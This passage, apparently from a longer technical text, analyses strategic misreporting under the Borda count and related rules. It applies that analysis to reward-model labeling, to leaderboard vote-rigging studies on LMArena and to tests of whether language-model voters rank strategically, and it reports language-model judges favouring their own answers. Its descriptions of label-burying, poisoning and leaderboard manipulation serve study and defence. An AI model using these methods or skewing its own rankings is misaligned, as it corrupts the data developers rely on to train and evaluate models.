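A language model can produce far more than nine responses to a prompt, and if they all count as options, the bound is not very reassuring. Berker and colleagues mention AI alignment and evaluation as settings where options may greatly outnumber raters. With ten raters and 50 responses, Borda's leverage is 48 and plurality's is 5. Among rules that give fixed points for each place, either Borda or plurality always has the lowest leverage, and it is Borda only when m − 2 is less than about half the number of raters. But a developer with only pooled labels cannot compute plurality.

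In practice, a rater can misreport only the comparisons they label. Burying a second choice, B, completely takes m − 2 false labels, one for each weaker response, so a rater who sees B in three such comparisons can take at most three wins from it. However, the bound on leverage assumes complete ballots. Suppose a supporter of A labels only B against C. A false label hurts B, while honest labels on that pair help it, so no number of additional honest raters labeling the same pair could match the effect of the lie. If the developer assigns pairs at random, misreporting is again worth m − 2 additional honest raters on average, because those raters will sometimes label A against B.

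### How often a misreport pays

Leverage measures the worst case, so a rule could have high leverage because of a handful of profiles and be safe from misreporting on all others. Studies of how often misreporting helps usually start by assuming *impartial culture*, under which each rater's ranking is independent of the others and equally likely to be any of the m! possible rankings.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) defines a rater's *manipulation power* as the chance that a random false ballot gets them a better result on a random profile. If making the rule a dictatorship or limiting it to two possible winners would require changing the result on at least a share ε of profiles, the raters' manipulation powers add up to at least Cε⁶, where C is a positive constant. If the rule also treats the options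 alike, the bound improves to C′ε². For a fixed ε, the chance that a randomly chosen rater gains from a random false ballot therefore shrinks no faster than 1/n as the number of raters, n, grows.

Their proof connects how often raters can gain by misreporting to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose we draw a random profile, and every rater then moves option c at random without changing the order of a and b. The probability that the winner was a before and is b afterwards is at most six times the sum of the manipulation powers. So if moving a third option often changes which of two others wins, raters must often be able to gain by misreporting. If it rarely does, the rule nearly satisfies IIA, and quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem imply that the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

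Later theorems cover more options. For rules that treat options alike, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, prove that with m ≥ 4 options and n raters, a random profile is manipulable with probability at least 10⁻⁴ε²n⁻³m⁻³⁰, where ε is the rule's distance from dictatorship. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) drops the equal-treatment requirement and proves a lower bound of ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶), where ε is now the distance from the nearest non-manipulable rule.

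These guarantees are very weak for groups of ordinary size. With 100 raters, four options and ε = ½, the first gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ and the second about 10⁻²⁷⁷. The original theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of about 10¹³⁸, which is a better bound than the second until there are around 220 raters. The two newer theorems show that the frequency cannot fall exponentially as raters are added, but they don't help estimate it for a particular rule.

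The more raters there are, the less often one of them can gain by misreporting, because a single ballot matters only in a near-tie. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, the share of profiles that any given rater can manipulate is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of raters.

### How large a coalition has to be

A group's power to change the result also depends on how its size compares with √n. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) recounts that Procaccia and Rosenschein proved this for most scoring rules and many distributions of ballots: a coalition that grows more slowly than √n almost never changes the result, while one that grows faster almost always can. Xia and Conitzer extended this kind of result to instant runoff, Copeland and minimax. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012)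 found that the chance of success for a coalition of size c√n rises smoothly from zero to one as c grows.

Under Borda, the square root comes from the typical size of the gap between two options' scores. Under impartial culture, each ballot's contribution to that gap has a mean of zero and a variance of m(m + 1)/6. After n ballots, the gap has a standard deviation of √(nm(m + 1)/6), which is about 183 points with four options and 10,000 raters. A rater who ranks A first and B second can shift the gap by 2 points by moving B to last place, so about 91 such raters can overcome a gap of typical size.

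Real opinion is rarely so evenly balanced. In the earlier example, where raters split 52 to 48, B led A by 4 points per 100 raters. If the same split holds in a larger group, the lead and the size of the coalition needed to overturn it both grow in proportion to n.

| Raters | Buriers needed for a typical gap if rankings are random | Buriers needed with the 52–48 split |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 9 | 3 |
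| 10,000 | About 91 | 201 |
| 1,000,000 | About 913 | 20,001 |

Hiring more raters therefore weakens a coalition of fixed size in both cases. But a coalition may instead be a fixed share of the raters, for example if it reflects a faction in the population. Hiring more raters then makes no difference with the 52–48 split, where about 2% is always enough. With random rankings it helps the coalition, because the share needed falls from 9% to 0.09%.

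### Comparing rules by frequency

Impartial culture is a poor basis for comparing rules because, under many rules, some coalition can gain on almost every large random profile. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, adds a minimal amount of agreement by having each rater adopt the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise pick a ranking at random. A profile counts as manipulable if some group of raters, however large, could misreport and get a result they all prefer while everyone else stays honest.

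In large groups, each rule then has a critical value of θ. Below it almost every profile is manipulable, and above it almost none is. For Borda the critical value is (m − 2)/(m + 1). To see why, suppose the reference ranking puts A first and B second. On honest ballots, A leads B by an average of θ points per rater. Half of the raters who rank at random, or (1 − θ)/2 of all raters, prefer B to A, and their honest ballots give B an average lead of (m + 1)/3. If they all put B first and A last, that lead becomes m − 1, a gain of 2(m − 2)/3 for each of them. B then overtakes A if (1 − θ)(m − 2)/3 is greater than θ, which means θ is below (m − 2)/(m + 1).

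| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 25% | 40% | 73% |
| Plurality | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| Plurality with runoff | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ten options, Borda resists coalitions only if nearly three quarters of raters share one complete ranking. In large groups, instant runoff resists them if there is any agreement among raters. Durand tested the model on data from Netflix and from FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for electoral reform. The overall rates of manipulability differed greatly between the two datasets, but the model largely predicted which rules were more manipulable than others and how that order changed with the number of options. Its predictions were less accurate for a few rules, including Bucklin and Coombs.

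Durand's measure counts a profile that only a very large coalition could overturn the same as one that three raters could overturn. Near Borda's critical value with four options, the coalition has to include practically all the raters who prefer B to A, or 30% of all raters.

The choice of distribution also affects any such comparison. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, tried to remove this dependence by calling one rule more manipulable than another only if a rater can gain under it on every profile where a rater can gain under the other. They found that this test almost never ranks the rules they studied. Plurality and Borda, for example, are each open to manipulation on some profiles where the other is not.

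### Why Borda has both reputations

Several studies of how often voting rules can be manipulated, going back to 1985, have found Borda more vulnerable than other rules. Berker and colleagues see no conflict between this and Borda's low leverage. Opportunities to manipulate Borda are common because every place on the ballot carries points, so almost any rater can shift the result a little. But honest ballots carry points in the same places, so a few more of them can have the same effect as the lie. Under plurality, a rater whose favourite cannot win has an opportunity only when the leaders are nearly tied. In that case, honest support for the favourite is wasted, and matching the effect of a single lie can take extra honest ballots equal in number to half the electorate.

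*Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (2019) calculates how often coalitions can manipulate Borda, plurality and antiplurality with four and five options, assuming every possible tally of rankings is equally likely. Antiplurality is by far the least often manipulable of the three, although its leverage is unlimited.

The right measure depends on what a manipulator can do. If an interest group can recruit raters as easily as it can coach them, leverage is the better measure, and Borda with few options gives the group little reason to lie. If a developer has already fixed the pool of raters, the group cannot add honest supporters, so its members will care whether a lie would work, and lies often work under Borda.

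### Finding a false ballot

Under Borda, a single rater can easily find a successful lie, if one exists, with the earlier method of filling the ballot one place at a time. Teplova and Ianovski restate a method that works for every scoring rule and avoids testing each place. The rater puts the options they prefer to the honest winner on top, starting with the one that has the most points from other raters, and puts all the others below, starting with the one that has the fewest. If any false ballot helps, this one does. In the example with 101 raters, the method gives the ballot c, b, a, d, which elects c by 226 points to 225.

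Two raters working together face a harder problem than one rater does. Each gives m − 1 points to the target, the option they want to elect, and must distribute 0, 1, …, m − 2 points among its rivals. Their combined points must not let any rival overtake the target. Suppose there are three rivals, and each can receive at most 2 points without overtaking the target. If both raters give them 0, 1 and 2 points in the same order, the totals are 0, 2 and 4, and the third rival overtakes the target. If the second rater reverses the order, each rival gets exactly 2 points and none overtakes it.

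When many rivals have different amounts of room to gain points, finding two ballots that fit can be very difficult. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-hard with just two manipulators, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

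Greedy methods weaken this protection. A greedy method settles one choice at a time by a simple rule, such as giving the most points to whichever rival has the most room left. In the small case above, the first rater gives out 0, 1 and 2, which leaves room for 2, 1 and 0, and the second rater gives those amounts. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) tested two greedy methods and found that in many elections they quickly produce an optimal manipulation. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) cites an exact method for two manipulators that is efficient when the rankings nearly fit along a single line, such as left to right in politics.

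The hardness also depends on having many options. With four options, there are only 24 possible ballots, so a coalition can try every way of dividing its members among them. In the 100-rater example, A's supporters don't need an algorithm, since three of them can just move B to the bottom.

### Knowing enough to lie safely

A single rater can follow the recipe knowing only the order of the other raters' total scores, but needs more information to know whether the lie will work or backfire. Berker and colleagues report that under many rules, a rater must know a large part of the other ballots to be certain a lie is safe. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, shows that for many common rules, finding a successful misreport becomes computationally intractable when the manipulators know other raters' rankings only in part.

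A rater who knows every honest ranking can still lose by misreporting if they misjudge how many like-minded raters will do the same. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, give a Borda example with 94 raters and three options, in which honest rankings give A 96 points, B 99 and C 87. Seventeen raters hold the ranking A, B, C and could try to elect A by reporting A, C, B. Each who does so moves a point from B to C. A wins if four to eight of them misreport, but C, their last choice, wins if ten or more do. If each tossed a coin to decide, A would have about a 49% chance of winning outright and C about a 31% chance.

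Misreporting by too few raters can be just as bad. In another of their Borda examples, 41 raters judge five options, and B leads C by 110 points to 109, with A on 102. Ten raters rank the options D, A, B, E, C, but each could report A, D, E, B, C, which gives A one more point and B one fewer. If eight or more do this, A wins, which they prefer to B. If only two to six do, B falls below C but A does not catch up with C, so C, their last choice, wins.

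Slinko and White call a lie *safe* if it can help the raters who tell it and never hurt them, however many raters with the same ranking join in. They prove that every non-dictatorial rule under which at least three options can win allows a safe lie on some profile. In the 94-rater example, the 15 raters who rank A, C, B can safely report C, A, B. B, their last choice, wins if everyone reports honestly, so no result can be worse for them. If 13 or more of them lie, C wins, and if fewer do, B still wins.

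These results assume that raters cannot coordinate, but an organised group can decide in advance how many members will lie. In the 94-rater example, if six of the 17 bury B and the rest stay honest, A wins with 96 points to 93 each for B and C. A still wins if two of the six forget or two others join in.

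## Evidence on who ranks strategically and how far AI systems can be moved

Under the Borda count, raters can often gain by submitting a false ranking, and can easily find one that works. Ballots alone can't show how many raters would do this, because the raters' true rankings are unknown. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by paying participants according to which option wins, so the experimenters set everyone's preferences.

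### Borda elections in the laboratory

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections with 144 people at the University of Bonn, who voted in committees of three on four options. Each option was worth a different sum to each player, counted in thalers worth €0.30 each. In one version, the payments were as follows.

| Player | Honest ranking | Thalers if each option wins, in that order |
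|---|---|---|
| A | a, b, c, d | 14, 9, 3, 0 |
| B | b, a, c, d | 17, 14, 6, 0 |
| C | c, b, a, d | 19, 16, 14, 0 |

On honest ballots, b wins with 7 points, against 6 for a, 5 for c and none for d. Player A can bury b by reporting a, d, c, b. Option b then falls to 5 points, level with c, and a wins with 6. (Kube and Puppe awarded 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which adds 3 to every total.)

Players B and C knew only their own payments. Player A always knew the other two players' payments, and in half of the sessions A also saw their ballots before voting. Each participant played three rounds, one in each role. The experiment used two sets of payments and two levels of information, and each of the four combinations produced 36 decisions by player A.

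The two sets of payments differed in whether a or b split the money equally. When A knew only the others' payments, 4 of 36 players (11%) with one set and 6 of 36 (17%) with the other cast a ballot that would have elected a if the others had voted honestly. When A could see the ballots, players took 50% and 52% of their opportunities to get a better result. Which set of payments was used made no significant difference.

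A lie that elected a instead of b earned player A 5 thalers, or €1.50. Informed players averaged €3.61 and €3.53 a round when they could see the ballots, compared with €3.28 and €2.68 when they couldn't. These averages include the players who stayed honest, so they don't measure the gain from lying alone.

Burying without seeing the ballots was also risky. If player B reports b, c, a, d, then A's false ballot elects c and pays A 3 thalers, whereas an honest ballot would still have elected b and paid 9. Since A could gain 5 thalers or lose 6, A should bury only if the chance of success is above 6/11, or about 55%. Players who knew only their own payments voted honestly about 75% of the time, so if B and C choose independently, both are honest about 56% of the time. This estimate is crude, because many dishonest ballots from B or C would cost A nothing, but it suggests that A's caution was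 reasonable.

Few informed players buried b, but across all four combinations only 31% of informed players gave their true ranking. When A could not see the ballots, 17 of 36 players with each set of payments put b first, although they preferred a. This is compromising, and it protects b from mistakes by the others, because b leads by 3 points instead of 1 if everyone else is honest. One participant explained that b already had many points from the other members and that the aim was to avoid ending up with a third or fourth choice.

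About a quarter of the uninformed players also misreported. To test whether they were trying to block an informed player, Kube and Puppe ran another experiment with 96 people, all of whom knew that nobody had extra information. In the roles of B and C, 73% voted honestly, almost the same share as before. Several participants' answers suggested that they wanted to do more in an experiment than copy out their own preferences. A rater pool may therefore contain many false rankings that serve no strategic purpose.

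Kube and Puppe regard 50% as an upper limit on how often people would manipulate outside the laboratory, where elections are more complicated and voters have less information. That seems right for individuals who act alone and have no practice, but an organised group could exceed it, because the group can tell its members what to report and plan for the risks.

Another laboratory study, *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015), compared the Borda count with plurality and approval voting. People voted honestly most often under plurality, and they also most often cast best responses, meaning votes that do as well as possible given how others are likely to vote. Both were least common under Borda, so people misreported their preferences more often under that rule and did so less effectively.

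### Learning to bury in peer assessment

In peer assessment, raters compete with the people whose work they rank. A student graded on a curve can gain by marking down a classmate of similar ability.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, studied how people rank strategically in a game with 20 players, each with a different value from 1 to 20. Each player learned the values of four others and ranked them, and a Borda count of all the rankings decided the final order. Nobody ranked themselves, so a player could rise only by pushing rivals down. The researchers told 55 students at Carnegie Mellon University to manipulate their rankings to improve their own position. The students played four rounds against programs that always ranked honestly, then a fifth against each other.

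Suppose a player worth 10 has to rank players worth 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest ranking is in that order. A better one for this player is 2, 16, 7, 12, from the farthest in value to the closest. The player worth 16 is probably out of reach and the player worth 2 is no threat, so ranking them high does little harm to this player's position. Stelmakh and colleagues calculate that if everyone else ranks honestly, this strategy raises a player's expected position wherever that player stands. Reversing the honest order gains nothing on average.

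| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rivals last | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Honest order reversed | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Other | 13% | 14% | 2% | 1% | 16% |

These percentages exclude players whose strategy the researchers couldn't classify. There were between 4 and 7 of these players in each of the first four rounds and 18 in the fifth. The 16% in the fifth round used a ranking designed to beat opponents who were burying their closest rivals.

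Half of the students began with a useless strategy, but nearly all had discovered burying within three rounds. The researchers helped by telling them after each of the first four rounds whether their ranking had done better than a random one, and by giving them a hint after the second. Paid raters rarely learn how their labels changed a reward model.

The experiment doesn't measure how many people would dishonestly rank a rival low without being asked. Stelmakh and colleagues chose a game because they expected many students to be honest in real homework grading, where manipulation counts as cheating. They cite a randomised study in which Balietti and colleagues detected strategic behaviour among reviewers who gave scores instead of rankings.

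Raters may also become less honest once their rankings have consequences. At the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, authors ranked their own submissions in an experiment that did not affect acceptance decisions. In the published discussion of the experiment, several statisticians and computer scientists asked what would happen if the rankings did affect them. *Rejoinder* (2026) accepts that an author might then rank a safe paper lower to lift a borderline one. It adds that authors could learn to do this over several years by experiment and imitation, since such conferences recur. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the argument is consistent with how quickly the students learned.

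### Language models as raters

Developers also use language models to rank other models' responses, and a language model could submit false rankings too. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*. The model receives a true ranking of three to five options, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-break, and must submit a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether any would get the model a better result than an honest one. The test has 600 elections under five rules, and in exactly half of them a false ballot can get a better result.

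Each election comes with four versions of the instructions. One asks for an honest ballot, one tells the model to get the best winner it can, one reminds it that honesty matters for collective decisions, and one gives it the role of an expert in voting theory. Comparing the four would separate a model's ability to manipulate from its inclination to do so.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published the test without results for any language model, but they calculated how well random ballots perform, which gives a baseline for later results.

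| Rule | Share of ballots that succeed when a lie can help |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

A model that succeeded in 13% of the manipulable Borda elections would therefore do no better than chance. Random ballots can also give the voter a worse winner, which lowers their average benefit. In elections where a lie can help, the best ballot improves the winner by an average of 1.26 places in the voter's true ranking, while a random ballot improves it by only 0.05.

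Evidence from smaller networks suggests that Borda is one of the easier rules to learn to manipulate. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote under eight rules, with different amounts of information about the other voters. The networks learned to manipulate Borda more easily than instant runoff. But they were trained specifically for the task, so the result is weak evidence of how a general language model behaves when someone asks it to rank responses.

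Language models seem to report rankings more honestly than people in a related setting. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had models act for participants in matching markets, where a procedure uses everyone's rankings to assign people to jobs or schools. Under two common procedures, the models reported their preferences truthfully at substantially higher rates than people in comparable experiments. One of these procedures is not strategyproof, and another procedure that is strategyproof did not always produce more honesty. The models' honesty therefore did not simply follow from the incentives, and it might change with different instructions.

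A language model can also distort a ranking without trying to change the result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, eight language models ranked answers from all eight. Every judge favoured its own answers, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. Claude Opus 5 was the clear winner with an average rank of 1.89, and the next five models averaged between 3.37 and 4.62. If one of eight equally weighted judges moved its own model from fifth place to first, that model's average rank would improve by half a place, which could reorder the middle group. The result doesn't suggest that the judges were strategic, but the effect on the other models is the same as if a judge had ranked them lower on purpose.

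### Adding votes to a leaderboard

The most detailed measurements of how far false votes can move an AI ranking come from leaderboards. LMArena is a public website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. It ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, so it shares the weaknesses of the Borda count. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several attacks on a public dataset of over 100,000 of these votes, covering 55 models, without adding votes to the live site.

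In each attack, the manipulator wants to raise the ranking of one model, the target. The voting attacks add at most 10,000 votes, or about 10% of the dataset.

| Attack | Largest gain | How widely it works |
|---|---|---|
| Votes chosen one at a time for the greatest immediate gain | 20 places | 23 models rise more than 10 places, and 8 reach the top five |
| Votes by a simple rule | 15 places | 21 models rise more than 10 places, and 15 reach the top five |
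| Nomination of 10 copies of one model | 15 places | Most gains are between 1 and 7 places |
| Prompts in a language that suits the target | 15 places | Several models reach the top five |
| Nomination followed by prompts | 45 places | 9 models rise more than 10 places |

A manipulator needs far fewer votes to make a small gain. Many models could rise two or three places with under 2,000 added votes, less than 2% of the total. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had taken part in more comparisons.

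The best predictor of how far votes could lift a model was the number of models scoring up to 50 points above it on the leaderboard's scale. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of direct comparisons, so a model just below a cluster of rivals can pass several of them with a small rise in its score. A jump of 15 places may therefore correspond to a modest change in how strong the model appears, but users who look only at its rank would not know that the change was modest.

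These figures depend on the manipulator being able to tell which models produced the responses. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty identifying the models would hamper the attack in practice, though they consider it feasible.

Moving a model up a larger leaderboard takes more false votes, roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its actual size to double, and found that adding votes equal to 10% of the total had about the same effect at every size. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. If the same proportions hold, a gain of two or three places there could take up to 100,000 false votes, and the largest gains about 500,000. The site's code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the study's dataset.

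### Votes on pairs without the target

Adding many votes for one's favourite would raise its rank under almost any rule. The failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) appears in votes on pairs that don't include the favourite, which can also change its rank.

With 55 models, a pair chosen uniformly at random includes the target only 2 times in 55, so about 360 of 10,000 votes would involve it. Under the simple rule in the table, the manipulator votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. Nearly all of the votes therefore bury a stronger model beneath a weaker one that the manipulator has no interest in promoting.

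A vote for the target raises its total against every rival, whereas burying a strong model helps the target only against that model. A vote on a pair that includes the target is therefore worth more, but most pairs on offer don't include it.

Fleisig and colleagues report only the combined effect, with no separate figure for votes on pairs without the target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), an earlier simulation study that uses the site's former name, reports that voting on every pair raised the target further than voting only on pairs that included it. Votes on other models therefore raise the target beyond what direct votes achieve. However, direct votes become more attractive if the manipulator can skip unwanted pairs without penalty, and Fleisig and colleagues note that skipping makes the attack more concentrated.

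The simple rule also moved more models into the top five than the method that chooses each vote for its immediate gain. This is probably because votes for the weaker model lower every model near the top, so a target just below the leaders gains from their losses as well as its own wins. For a target in the middle, the same votes raise many models below it, so choosing each vote for its immediate gain can work better.

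Even when raters answer honestly, the order of two models depends somewhat on which other models are included. Fleisig and colleagues removed one company's family of models at a time, refitted the scores and compared the order of the remaining models. Some models moved by up to four places. Removing votes also reduces precision, so they compared these shifts with the effect of removing the same number of votes at random. Random removal explained only some of the movement. When they removed single models, the shift was larger than random removal could produce for 38% of models.

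### Added models and chosen prompts

In the nomination attack, the manipulator submits copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. The copied model doesn't have to resemble the target. One model rose from 19th place to fourth, but the average gain was 2.7 places.

If the Bradley–Terry model described the votes exactly, adding copies of a model would leave the other models' scores unchanged apart from chance. Copies matter because some models do unusually well against particular opponents, so the choice of opponents affects the score. But the simulation probably exaggerates this effect because it duplicates the original model's past results, so ten copies repeat any lucky win ten times. Real copies would receive new votes, and luck would tend to even out.

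With 100,000 votes that each compare two models, an average model appears in about 3,600, so ten copies also add about 36,000 votes. On a live leaderboard, ordinary users would supply those votes, so a company would only have to submit the models and wait.

A manipulator can raise a model's rank without casting false votes, by writing prompts in a language where the model does well and voting for the better response. Adding Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th place, and adding Croatian prompts moved another from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 prompts were enough to change some ranks.

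Here too, chance may account for part of the gain. Fleisig and colleagues chose each model's best language from those with at least 20 votes and then copied the results up to 10,000 times in total. A model that happened to win most of 20 votes would look excellent in that language. In their regression, a model gained more when its best language had fewer votes, which supports this concern. But gains of up to 14 places remained when they split the prompts by broad traits such as creativity or mathematics. Those groups presumably contain many more votes than Scots or Croatian, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

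The 45-place gain came from combining nomination and prompts, without any strategic voting. It exceeds 30 places, the sum of the largest gains from each method alone. But the combination raised only nine models by more than 10 places, whereas strategic voting alone raised 23 by that much. The 45-place gain is therefore an extreme case, and the voting results are a better guide to what a manipulator could expect for an ordinary model.

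### Wrong labels in reward-model training

Unlike leaderboard votes, which change a model's reputation, labels used to fit a reward model change what a developer trains a model to do. The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to their effect, because the effect depends on which labels are wrong.

In the 100-rater example, B leads A by 4 wins when the raters give all 600 labels honestly. Careless raters, strategic raters and outside attackers would each produce different errors.

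| Who gives wrong labels | Which labels are wrong | Number needed to put A ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | A random selection | On average, more than half of all labels |
| A's supporters | B against C or D | 5 of 600 |
| An attacker who controls any rater's answers | A against B | 3 of 600 |

Random errors shrink every difference in the same proportion. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, B's expected lead falls from 4 wins to 3.2 but does not reverse. With only 600 labels, A would still come out ahead by chance about a third of the time, but this becomes very unlikely with many more labels and the same split. A developer may therefore have less of a problem if 10% of labels are wrong at random than if 1% are wrong in the same direction.

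A's supporters already label A above B honestly, so they can only bury B, and each false label takes one win from B. The attacker can also change the answers of people who prefer B. Each of these changes takes a win from B and gives one to A, so it has twice the effect.

An attacker can also have a wider range of goals. Strategic raters want the trained model to give responses they really prefer. An attacker may want it to misbehave only in unusual circumstances, or may want to ruin it. Experiments on attackers therefore don't show what raters with a stake in the result would do. A defence against strange or malicious labels may also miss raters who bury a rival in a close contest.

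When two responses are far apart, a small group changes much less. The jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues indicates the rough scale, although nobody in it was lying. When half of the labels followed each of two standards, the reward model preferred harmful responses at a rate close to the midpoint of the rates each standard produced alone. If the effect of a small block of labels were also proportional to its size, 2% of labels would change that rate by about one percentage point.

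These two cases are consistent because a small organised group could reverse the order of two nearly tied responses, but would barely move a score that most labels agree on. The group's influence over a whole model therefore depends on how many of the choices that matter to it are close. Leaderboards show the same pattern, with models in dense clusters moving furthest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for systems that learn how to combine preferences.

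### Routes open to an interest group

An interest group could try to change an AI system by ranking strategically through paid raters, user feedback, a public consultation or a leaderboard. These channels differ in who sets the options, what participants can learn about the contest and what share of the rankings the group could supply.

| Route | Who picks the options | What participants know | What share a group could hold |
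|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater pool | The developer, whose model writes the responses | The instructions and the responses they see | Possibly large in a small pool, but members have to get hired |
| User feedback | The model writes the responses and users write the prompts | Their own conversations | Small overall, but possibly large on an obscure topic |
| Public consultation on a model's rules | The organiser, and participants if they may add proposals | The proposals, and sometimes the running totals | Possibly large if anyone may join and turnout is low |
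| Leaderboard | Companies that submit models, while users write the prompts | The published ranking | Small on the largest boards, larger on specialised ones |

Paid raters have the most direct influence on a reward model. If 50 raters split in the same proportions as in the 100-rater example, with 26 preferring B and 24 preferring A, two raters who buried B would put A ahead. But the developer decides which responses raters compare, and raters don't see the scores or one another's labels. They would also have to bury the same kind of response across many prompts without knowing where the result was close. In the Bonn experiments, people with this little information mostly ranked honestly, and few of those who knew more but couldn't see the ballots tried to bury. A group could overcome some of that hesitation by training its members in advance, but they would still lack the information.

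Users who give feedback can choose its subject, which resembles the leaderboard attack by prompts. A group that supplies most of the feedback on a specialised topic holds a majority there and can get the result it wants by answering honestly. The effect may not spread to other topics, because reward models can learn to treat recognisable kinds of prompt differently, but this matters little to a group that cares about only one issue.

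A public consultation gives a group more opportunities to manipulate the result if it asks people to rank complete lists of proposed rules. With 1,000 participants, four proposals and the same 52–48 split, 21 buriers are enough to change the winner. With 20 proposals, three are enough if everyone honestly ranks A and B above the other 18. If participants may add proposals, they can also nominate near-copies of their own proposals. Publishing running totals would help a group judge whether burying is safe. In the Bonn experiments, seeing the actual ballots at least tripled the rate of successful or intended manipulation.

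A consultation that asks people to accept or reject each proposal separately would not give them the same opportunity to act strategically, because rejecting one proposal would not raise another. Some consultations also don't bind the developer, so a group could win the ranking and still fail to change the model.

Leaderboards give manipulators the most information, since anyone can see which models are close. Companies with an interest in the results also supply the models being ranked. But rankings influence a model's behaviour indirectly. Fleisig and colleagues point out that they affect which models people use, what companies can advertise and where funding goes. They add that if developers later test new models on the same prompts, a skewed set will also favour models similar to the target. The company that sells a model might gain a great deal from moving it up a leaderboard, but a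 political group that wanted the model to answer differently would gain little.

### Documented cases

People have organised to exploit the Borda count in real elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite the political scientist Benjamin Reilly, who documented strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, a Pacific island state that uses the Borda count for some elections, and found both effective. In an older case, Daunou complained about members of the French National Institute who put strong competitors last, but he did not show that anyone coordinated this.

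The evidence for AI systems comes mostly from simulations. None of the studies above documents an organised group that buried options in reward-model data, user feedback or a consultation on a model's rules. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move models on live leaderboards.

The closest real dispute concerns companies rather than voters. Fleisig and colleagues recount that Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that LMArena's rankings benefited some providers through pre-release testing, uneven sampling of models and the silent withdrawal of others. LMArena disputes how serious these problems are. Even if correct, the criticism concerns unequal access rather than false votes or models submitted to push a rival down.

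The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A false label looks the same as an honest difference of opinion, and a group that changed the result of a close contest with 1% of the labels would be hard to detect in pooled data. Developers who keep each rater's answers separately could look for coordinated patterns, but outsiders who see only the finished model could not.

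## Aggregation rules that resist misreporting and what they cost

A designer can get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by limiting the rankings raters may submit, by holding votes on smaller questions, or by using a lottery. Each method loses something the Borda count provides.

### The median on a line

Suppose five raters choose how cautious a model should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their favourite settings are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and each rater likes a setting less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. If the developer takes the average, the result is 5.4, and the rater who wants 8 can raise it to 5.8 by reporting 10. If the developer takes the median, the result is 5, and that rater cannot raise it, because any report of 5 or more leaves the median at 5 and any lower report reduces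 it.

The median also resists misreporting by coalitions. To raise it above 5, at least one of the raters at 2, 3 and 5 would have to report a number above 5, but all three prefer 5 to anything higher. Similarly, lowering it would require a report below 5 from at least one rater at 5 or above, and those raters all prefer 5 to anything lower.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the designer can add fixed votes before taking the median without giving any rater a reason to lie. Two extra votes at 0, for example, lower the result here from 5 to 3. A rule that uses only raters' favourite points and treats raters alike is strategyproof only if it is a median of this sort.

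The median does not account for how much raters care. If each rater loses one unit for every step away from their favourite, a setting of 5 gives the smallest possible total loss, 12. But if the raters at 8 and 9 lose ten units per step, the total loss is 75 at a setting of 5 and 24 at a setting of 8. The developer cannot correct for this by asking raters how much they care, because they would then have a reason to exaggerate.

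In the 100-rater example, the rankings B, A, C, D and A, B, C, D are both single-peaked when the options are placed on a line in the order B, A, C, D. B has 52 of the 100 first places, so the median is B, and A's supporters cannot change that by burying B. Single-peaked preferences don't protect the Borda count, though, because the burying ballot A, C, D, B is single-peaked on the same line, so a developer could not reject it as impossible. B's supporters couldn't retaliate, because the only single-peaked ballot with B first is their honest one.

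### Rankings under which Borda is strategyproof

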